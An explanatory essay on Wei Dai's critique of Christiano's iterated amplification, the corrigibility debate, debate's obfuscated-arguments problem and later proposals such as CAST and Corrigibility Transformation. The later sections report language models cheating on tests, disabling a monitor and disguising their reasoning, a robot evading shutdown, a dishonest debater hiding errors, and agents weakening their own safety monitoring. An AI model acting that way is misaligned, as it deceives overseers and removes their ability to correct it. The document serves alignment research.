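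Christiano was willing to call a system aligned even if it acted on a correlation it couldn't explain, because a well-meaning human assistant with the same limits would do the same. A good outcome then depends on what the system can notice. For example, he wanted to assume that if a system can devise a plan that scores well because the plan kills someone, the system can also notice the killing and see that it should check with a human. He thought that developers could test some assumptions of this kind, that others would take more work even to state, and that such assumptions would be false in some situations. He set these problems aside because he saw no way to avoid them and stay competitive, and had little reason to think them worse than other mistakes an AI might make. Wei Dai later asked in which areas IDA would be smarter or dumber than people once it reached roughly human level overall,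 and received no reply.

### Correcting errors in a tree of questions

Even a good procedure will sometimes produce a bad translation. A neural network can learn from the mistake by gradient descent, which calculates how a small change in each connection weight would affect the error and adjusts the weights to reduce it. Wei Dai asked what the equivalent was for meta-execution. If a customer sends back a batch of badly translated sentences, something in an enormous tree of questions has to change, but H's answers are fixed.

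Saunders first suggested running several versions of a query with different approaches, and keeping a store of background knowledge that the system updates after feedback. Wei Dai objected that different versions won't help if the whole field of linguistics is wrong about some concept, since every overseer will make the same mistake. Saunders agreed, but thought feedback on the final output could still help if developers designed the tree so that errors were traceable. The system would start from a wrong word, find the overseer who produced it, check which of that overseer's inputs was wrong, and follow that input back to its source.

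Wei Dai replied with the example of translating a sentence that has two meanings into a language that forces the translator to choose one. One large subtree estimates how likely the first meaning is, and another does the same for the second. If the system chooses wrongly, it isn't clear which of the many small judgments caused the error. A programmer debugging translation software can use their own sense of the language to tell whether an intermediate result is reasonable, but overseers who see only fragments can't.

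Saunders then proposed to work backwards from the corrected answer. At each question, an overseer would ask how to change the answers to the sub-questions to bring the result closer to correct, then repeat this one level down. This resembles gradient descent, but he thought it might work better than gradient descent because an overseer may understand a step well enough to see more than the effect of a small adjustment. Wei Dai replied that the fault might lie in how an overseer combined the answers, or in any of several sub-answers, and that following all the possibilities might take exponential time.

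Saunders thought the computation required could stay proportional to the original computation if the system visited each question once and slightly adjusted all of that question's inputs, as neural networks do. This would require keeping everything that might need correcting in an editable store of knowledge. He admitted that this would be harder with discrete answers than with a network's continuous numbers, and that trying out combinations could make the amount of computation exponential again. In his example, an overseer looks up a vase, finds nothing and lets it break. The system then records that vases are breakable, and the next lookup leads to more careful handling. The hard part is using the broken vase and a huge tree of decisions to work out that this fact was missing.

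Christiano didn't expect to use a mechanism of this kind. He would add the bad experience to a database, or use amplification to update a small summary, and then "trust the mechanism that makes decisions from that database". He wanted the system to make fewer errors than a reinforcement learning agent, rather than correct them in the same way. He said he wasn't exactly sure what the mechanism should look like.

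Wei Dai asked whether IDA would have to be capable of general scientific research. Its overseers might lack a concept such as implicature (what a speaker suggests without stating it), and IDA would then have to invent it. If IDA can always invent whatever tools it lacks, no example of a hard task could count against it. Christiano answered that a reinforcement learning agent manages without scientific research, so IDA should find a safe version of the mechanism that agent uses. Wei Dai pointed out that the agent finds its mechanism by searching for weights that do well in practice. Christiano had already called searching for trees that do well in practice "scary business", because it brings back the usual problems of machine learning. He replied that some trial and error was unavoidable and that developers should minimize it and do it carefully.

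Dai and Christiano never agreed in the thread on a counterpart to gradient descent. Christiano answered the worry about running time, since his method allows the tree to use an exorbitant amount of computation. But he didn't say how the system would identify the judgment that needs to change, or carry out the necessary trial and error safely.

### Learning values now and later

The gap matters most for human values, where feedback is less clear than a customer's complaint about a translation. Wei Dai asked whether H would need a theory of how to represent and update values before training, whether the system would develop one before learning about the user, or whether it would improvise. Christiano expected it to improvise. The system might record that the user mostly cares about one thing in certain situations, but that this could change if the system could influence something else. Each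 part of the record would point to a large tree of further detail. He compared this to humans, who also have informal ideas about values and expect to make them more precise over time.

Wei Dai saw two risks in having the system improvise a way to learn human values. In the short run, it may be much worse than what people do naturally. People have expectations about human values, partly inherited and partly learned over a lifetime, and they learn more in a way that nobody understands. In the long run, the system may also be worse than people at improving its methods. That depends on metaphilosophy, the ability to work out how to answer questions that have no settled method, which may also rely on changes in the brain that people can't put into words. Wei Dai considered the two risks independent, so good performance in one period would not show that the other was safe.

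Christiano's response to the long-run risk was that IDA can admit ignorance or delegate. Wei Dai pointed out that IDA would still need enough metaphilosophical competence to recognize when to do so, or a user with enough to step in. Christiano also doubted that the two risks were special, since the same reasoning could yield thousands of independent risks, one for each important ability that might fail to carry over to machines, such as negotiating treaties, making laws or anticipating problems five years ahead.

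Wei Dai answered that an AI could replace many of those abilities with a few general methods, such as planning from consequences, learning from historical data or applying metaphilosophy. But value learning and metaphilosophy need their own substitutes, and some of the general methods depend on them. For example, an AI that is good at planning could work out better laws, but only if it knows what the laws are supposed to achieve. Christiano didn't see why the other abilities would be so easy to replace, since people rely on many rules of thumb in each of them. He was not that concerned about the long run if the short-run behaviour was reasonable, because reasonable behaviour includes avoiding catastrophic overconfidence.

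In his last comment on the subject, Wei Dai described how the long run could still go wrong. The AI might make changes that worsen its way of learning values, or find no improvements it can be confident in. It might improve too slowly compared with other intellectual progress, or settle on something other than what a human would or should have reached. In each case it might not realize what was happening or know how to correct it. Christiano did not reply. No one answered Wei Dai's question elsewhere in the thread about how much an amplified impoverished overseer could safely learn about helping people, and whether that would be enough to attract users and protect their interests against malign AIs.

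## How has the objection fared in later judgments of iterated amplification?

When Wei Dai's post appeared, Christiano had already promised $10,000 in *Prize for probable problems* (2018) for the best evidence that his approach to AI safety was doomed. Entries were due by 20 April. Wei Dai won $5,000 for the post and the discussion around it. The commenter eric_langlois won $3,000 for an argument about security amplification, and Saunders won $2,000 for explaining a design constraint that Christiano thought would make people less optimistic.

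The announcement included Christiano's list of obstacles that could make the plan fail. The first was that important parts of human thinking might be too big to learn safely from a person and impossible to break down safely. Christiano had published this general form of Wei Dai's dilemma in March. He also listed that corrigibility might be incoherent, too hard to learn, or lost during amplification. Wei Dai connected the two obstacles by arguing that corrigibility is itself one of the parts that are too big.

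Langlois argued that small inputs might not even provide the intended security. Meta-execution can in principle carry out any computation, because one pointer can hold a program's data and another can record the current position in the program. Langlois suspected that any version useful enough to answer general questions would have this ability in practice. An attacker could then write an input that makes the group of overseers run a program of the attacker's choice, although no single overseer ever sees anything corrupting. Hackers do something similar in return-oriented programming, where they can't add code to a system but can chain together fragments of its existing code. Saunders added that overseers who see very little may find it harder to notice such an input. If Langlois and Wei Dai were both right, the restriction would have serious drawbacks and protect only the individual overseers.

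### Doubts about corrigibility itself

Armstrong's criticism would apply even to an overseer who sees everything. In *The limits of corrigibility*, he imagined a valet whose elderly billionaire employer wants to leave money to a good charity but has only a vague idea of what makes one good. Whatever the valet teaches the billionaire will shape his values as well as his choice. Forbidding certain techniques doesn't help much if the valet can lead him to any conclusion through an honest and pleasant conversation. Cases like this led Armstrong to doubt that strong corrigibility could avoid the problem of human values.

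Christiano replied that the user can ask the AI what it is trying to achieve. If it admits that it wants to change the user's beliefs, the user can tell it to stop. If it lies, further questions will force it to tell ever more elaborate lies, which is a clear failure of corrigibility. Wei Dai answered with the example of an AI that is completely honest but has a slightly biased understanding of moral philosophy. It offers to explain some arguments, does so clearly, and convinces the user of something false. No question would expose a lie, and the AI would then defer to a user whose values had changed, so the "basin of attraction" would move with the user. Christiano accepted this and considered it a separate, lower-priority problem.

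Yudkowsky doubted that training could produce corrigibility at all. In a comment later in 2018, he accepted that corrigibility probably has a core simpler than the whole of human values, but he thought a system was unlikely to learn that core from human-labelled examples. He compared a deferential superintelligence to an otherwise perfectly rational one that believes 51 is prime. Such a mind may be possible, but almost everything else it learns about arithmetic will push it towards noticing that 51 is 3 × 17. Similarly, he expected almost any detailed way of thinking to lead the system away from deference as it became smarter.

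Yudkowsky also argued that people are intelligent partly because of processes they can't put into words. Someone who can reason aloud about Go but can't learn from playing it lacks part of general intelligence, so an overseer who checks only verbal steps will miss something essential. This is close to Wei Dai's premise about translators. But Wei Dai's argument allows that larger inputs might help, while Yudkowsky's gives little reason to expect that.

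Christiano thought there was more than a one in three chance that alignment is the kind of problem where a method, once it works, keeps working as AI improves. He thought Yudkowsky was more than 90% confident that alignment is not that kind of problem.

### Christiano's retrospective

In 2021 a reader asked Christiano why he had started working on other algorithms, given that people had been raising hard cases such as translation for years. Christiano answered that he had always been able to imagine each of his versions of iterated amplification failing. Until mid-2017, though, he had thought it plausible that something like it would work without too many big changes.

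He recalled first discussing the translation example at a workshop, which he thought was in 2016. At the time he hoped that learning could happen inside the tree of questions, with overseers examining the data and drawing conclusions from it. The main open problem seemed to be keeping that learning process aligned. Around the same time, he began to think that amplification could at best provide an "enlightened prior", a well-considered starting point for learning from evidence. He then moved into applied work, which he said was a large part of why his views stopped changing so quickly. By early 2018 he had concluded that the plan needed "more fundamental extra ingredients".

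The main difficulty he described concerns the intermediate results of learning. Suppose overseers want to learn translation from a million pairs of sentences. They could split the collection in half, summarize what can be learned from each half, and combine the summaries. But each summary has to preserve anything that might matter when combined with the other, such as how often each phrase had each translation, and in what contexts. A 20-word sentence contains 210 phrases, so half a million sentences of that length contain up to 105 million phrases to keep track of.

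The distilled model must translate a new sentence in one step. It can't memorize all of these summaries, and it can't reread half a million sentences to recreate them each time. An ordinary neural network avoids this problem by compressing what it learns into its connection weights, but then no overseer can follow the reasoning that justifies its answer. Christiano did not think the original approach must obviously fail, and he said that nobody had written very clean arguments against it.

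His second reason was that very large trees of reasoning may be untrustworthy even if a model can memorize them. This came from research on debate, a related proposal in which two AIs argue for different answers and a human judges between them. Barnes and Christiano reported in *Debate update* that, in trials with human debaters and judges, a dishonest debater could often build an argument with a fatal error that was very hard to locate. They called this the obfuscated arguments problem.

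Barnes and Christiano's simplest example asks whether RSA-2048, an enormous number used as a test in cryptography, has any prime factors. An honest debater uses a standard test to show that it does. A dishonest one picks a number X and says that there is no prime factor below X and none above it. The honest debater knows that at least one of these claims is false, but can't tell which without information about the factors, which are extremely hard to find. The dishonest debater can likewise insist that the honest proof contains an error they can't locate. Barnes and Christiano thought a judge could learn to reject this trick. They worried more about the physics questions in their trials, where they could build arguments of this kind that they couldn't distinguish from honest ones.

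A debater can build such an argument by choosing a sub-claim that is probably true if the answer is right and has about a 50% chance of being true if the answer is wrong. The debater then argues that this claim supports the answer, and repeats the process many times. Almost every step in the argument may be sound. If one step in a thousand is false, a judge who checks 20 steps at random has only a 2% chance of finding a false one.

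The same difficulty affects IDA, because an overseer combining answers from a huge tree has to trust steps that nobody has checked. Barnes and Christiano had hoped that such methods could verify anything that can be explained in understandable steps, however many it takes. They came to think that the explanation must be short enough to check or robust enough to survive a few errors. They observed that experts often trust a concept from experience and may have no short argument for it that a layperson could follow. Later theoretical work on debate still treats obfuscation as an obstacle for protocols that split problems recursively.

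Wei Dai anticipated a weakness in iterated amplification that Christiano later accepted. His objection and that weakness both involve knowledge that a system gains from large amounts of data and can't pass on in small pieces. Wei Dai came closest to Christiano's later view when he asked in the thread how a tree of overseers could learn from its mistakes. But there is little evidence that the post changed Christiano's mind. Christiano dated his own doubts to early 2018 and the translation example to about 2016, and the contest announcement already contained the general worry. He also didn't mention corrigibility when he explained why the plan needed new ingredients.

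Christiano said that his OpenAI colleague Geoffrey Irving was never as worried about these problems, partly because Irving wanted a method good enough to work in practice, whereas Christiano wanted one that would be safe in the worst case. Christiano's next candidate was imitative generalization, which searches for background knowledge that people find plausible and that helps them predict the data. He called it a significant improvement but did not expect it to be the final answer.

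### What the experiments tested

The 2018 experiments by Christiano and colleagues come closer to testing small pieces than their toy tasks suggest. The hand-written algorithm that stood in for the overseer never saw a whole problem. In one task, the goal was to find where an item ends up after k applications of a permutation, a rule σ that sends each of up to 64 items to another. To find σ⁵(x), the overseer asks for σ²(x), asks for σ² of the result, and then looks up one more step. The trained model received the full rule and could use its own method to reach the answer.

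The experimenters had to consult the overseer algorithm between 6,000 times, for evaluating chains of definitions, and 24,000 times, for finding shortest paths. They started with problems of size 8 and made them larger whenever the model predicted at least 85% of its training answers correctly. Errors accumulated somewhat, because an answer that needs one more level of splitting depends on several answers from the level below, but the model still learned all five tasks.

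This is evidence that an overseer who sees only fragments can train a model to handle the whole. It has little bearing on Wei Dai's claim, because the fragments kept everything the overseer needed. In the shortest-path task, for example, the overseer could check whether two points were connected and return a question mark if the replies were inconsistent. An overseer has no equally mechanical way to check whether a request has a second meaning, and the tasks had no user whom the system could mislead or disempower.

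Ought, a research nonprofit, worked on splitting problems among real people. *Have people given up on iterated distillation and amplification?*, a question on an online forum, said that these attempts had failed and had made many people pessimistic about the idea. It also pointed out that Ought had focused on sub-problems that a person could finish quickly, which IDA doesn't require. Christiano's preferred version instead limited how much each person sees, a restriction at least as severe. A failure with short tasks would therefore count somewhat against the hope that small pieces are enough for competence. Neither Ought's work nor the 2018 experiments tested whether a group loses corrigibility when its members see less. Testing this would require giving groups the same requests with different limits on input, and measuring how often they mislead the user or fail to ask before a serious step.

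### Language models took the other side of the dilemma

In March 2024 Wei Dai said that AI laboratories were not deploying IDA or debate. They had instead built language models, which learn to predict the next word in long passages of ordinary text. Developers then adjust the models using examples and ratings of complete answers. The models therefore learn idiom, ambiguity and a good deal about what people want, and they learn it from whole inputs, as Wei Dai said translators do.

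Wei Dai asked in 2018 why a developer wouldn't just train an ordinary model on texts and recordings, and the laboratories later did roughly that. This removed the main reason to expect an AI that means well but reads every request too literally. It also gave up the safeguard that small inputs were supposed to provide, since a long and carefully written message can reach the model intact, and a persuasive answer can reach the person rating it. The success of language models shows that large inputs can teach a system about people, which Wei Dai never doubted, but not that they are a safe way to learn corrigibility.

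A commenter on *Prize for probable problems* had similarly worried that policymakers facing a war or economic competition might deploy the version of IDA with large inputs before anyone had solved the problem of attacks on the overseer. The commenter thought this version would look plausibly safe even without a solution, and that policymakers might consider the attacks too esoteric to justify a delay.

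Wei Dai has remained critical of the plan. *Problems I've tried to legibilize*, his November 2025 list of AI risks that he had tried to make clear to others, has separate entries for corrigibility and IDA, and also includes manipulation of humans by AI, intentional or not. In the discussion below the list, he wrote that Christiano had acknowledged some of his criticisms of IDA and proposed solutions, but that he was "not convinced" the solutions really work. By then he cared less about speeding up research on such problems than about making sure that company leaders, officials and voters knew of them before anyone deployed very powerful AI.

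### Two other routes to corrigibility

Some researchers have kept corrigibility as a goal without trying to build it from small pieces. In *0. CAST* (2024), Max Harms of MIRI proposed that developers make it an AI's only goal, and argued that training for it alongside other desirable properties is probably a bad idea. *Corrigibility as a Singular Target* (2025) describes an AI whose overriding aim is to help a designated person understand, correct and control it. Potham and Harms, who wrote the paper, hope such an AI would try to become more corrigible over time, much as Christiano hoped in his basin-of-attraction argument.

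Potham and Harms's examples require the kind of understanding that Wei Dai thought would be lost when work is split into fragments. An AI that fetches coffee should check that the cup won't burn anyone and that nobody will mind losing the coffee. If someone tells it to throw away all the food in a pantry, it should not give the unexpired cans to a food bank, because it would then be pursuing a goal other than keeping that person in control. A system trained on whole texts has a better chance of learning these distinctions, but it also learns unwanted associations. Language models connect "corrigibility" with general ethics and with balancing the interests of many people, so Potham and Harms suggest using the invented word "anapartistic" in training.

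They propose tests on models from 7 billion to more than 70 billion parameters, but report no results. In an interview with Robert Wiblin recorded in October 2025, Harms said that essentially no empirical work had followed his proposal. The proposal describes what corrigible behaviour should look like, without evidence that training can reliably produce it.

Hudson (2025), in *Corrigibility Transformation*, starts from a much narrower definition. A goal is corrigible if it gives the AI no incentive to avoid changes to that goal that arrive through designated channels. The method takes almost any existing goal and turns it into one with this property. It first gives the AI a free option to refuse updates, and then scores each action *a* as follows:

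R(*a*, refuse) = Q(*a*, refuse)

R(*a*, accept) = Q(*a*, refuse) + δ

Here Q(*a*, refuse) is the total reward the AI would expect under its original goal if it took the action and refused any update, and δ is a small bonus. The AI chooses whatever has the highest immediate score and gives no weight to later rewards.

Suppose a robot can go straight to its target, past a point where it may receive a shutdown request, or first make a detour to disable such requests. The direct route is worth 10 if the robot refuses to shut down and 5 if it accepts, and the detour is worth 8 either way. Under the original goal, the robot scores highest by taking the direct route and refusing. If the developer forbids refusal, the robot will make the detour, since 8 is more than 5. With δ = 0.1, the new scores for accepting are 10.1 on the direct route and 8.1 on the detour, so the robot takes the direct route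 and accepts shutdown if the request comes. Hudson proves that, under certain conditions, the new goal does not reduce performance as long as no update arrives.

In a simulated grid like this one, the method usually produced the intended behaviour, while the alternatives almost never did. In a second grid, where an update would change which fruit the AI picked, the method came closest to the intended behaviour, though a large reward for accepting updates did about as well.

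Hudson also tried the method on three language models by describing the new goal in their instructions. The models had to write code for tests that they could pass only by cheating. Hudson told them that a monitor would read their reasoning and shut them down if it detected a plan to cheat. The August 2026 version gives these average results:

| Instructions to the model | Cheated | Disabled the monitor | Tried to disguise its reasoning |
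|---|---|---|---|
| Pass the tests | 91.7% | No option given | 16.2% |
| Pass the tests, with an option to disable the monitor | 87.0% | 73.4% | 17.3% |
| Pursue the transformed goal, with the same option | 92.2% | 1.0% | 0.1% |

The models with the transformed goal almost stopped resisting correction but cheated as often as before. Christiano drew the same distinction in the bank example, where breaking the rules was a mistake but hiding it would have been incorrigible. The result suggests that a system can have the narrow property without a subtle model of its user. It doesn't support the hope that the narrow property is enough for safety. Hudson notes that a corrigible AI may do serious damage before anyone sends an update, or prevent a shutdown by accident. The original goal has to make the AI keep people well enough informed to know when to intervene. The experiment changed only the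 models' instructions, so it doesn't show what would happen if developers trained a model on the transformed goal. ICML, a major machine learning conference, included *Corrigibility Transformation* in its 2026 programme.

Outside an experiment, it can be hard to tell a mistake from resistance to correction, because Christiano's distinction depends on why the system acted. OpenAI faced this problem in October 2026, when it disclosed that its agents had weakened its safety monitoring while carrying out tasks (ABC News, *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring*, 2026). It had not determined whether the agents were following instructions too zealously or tending to evade monitoring (The Korea Times, *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors*, 2026).
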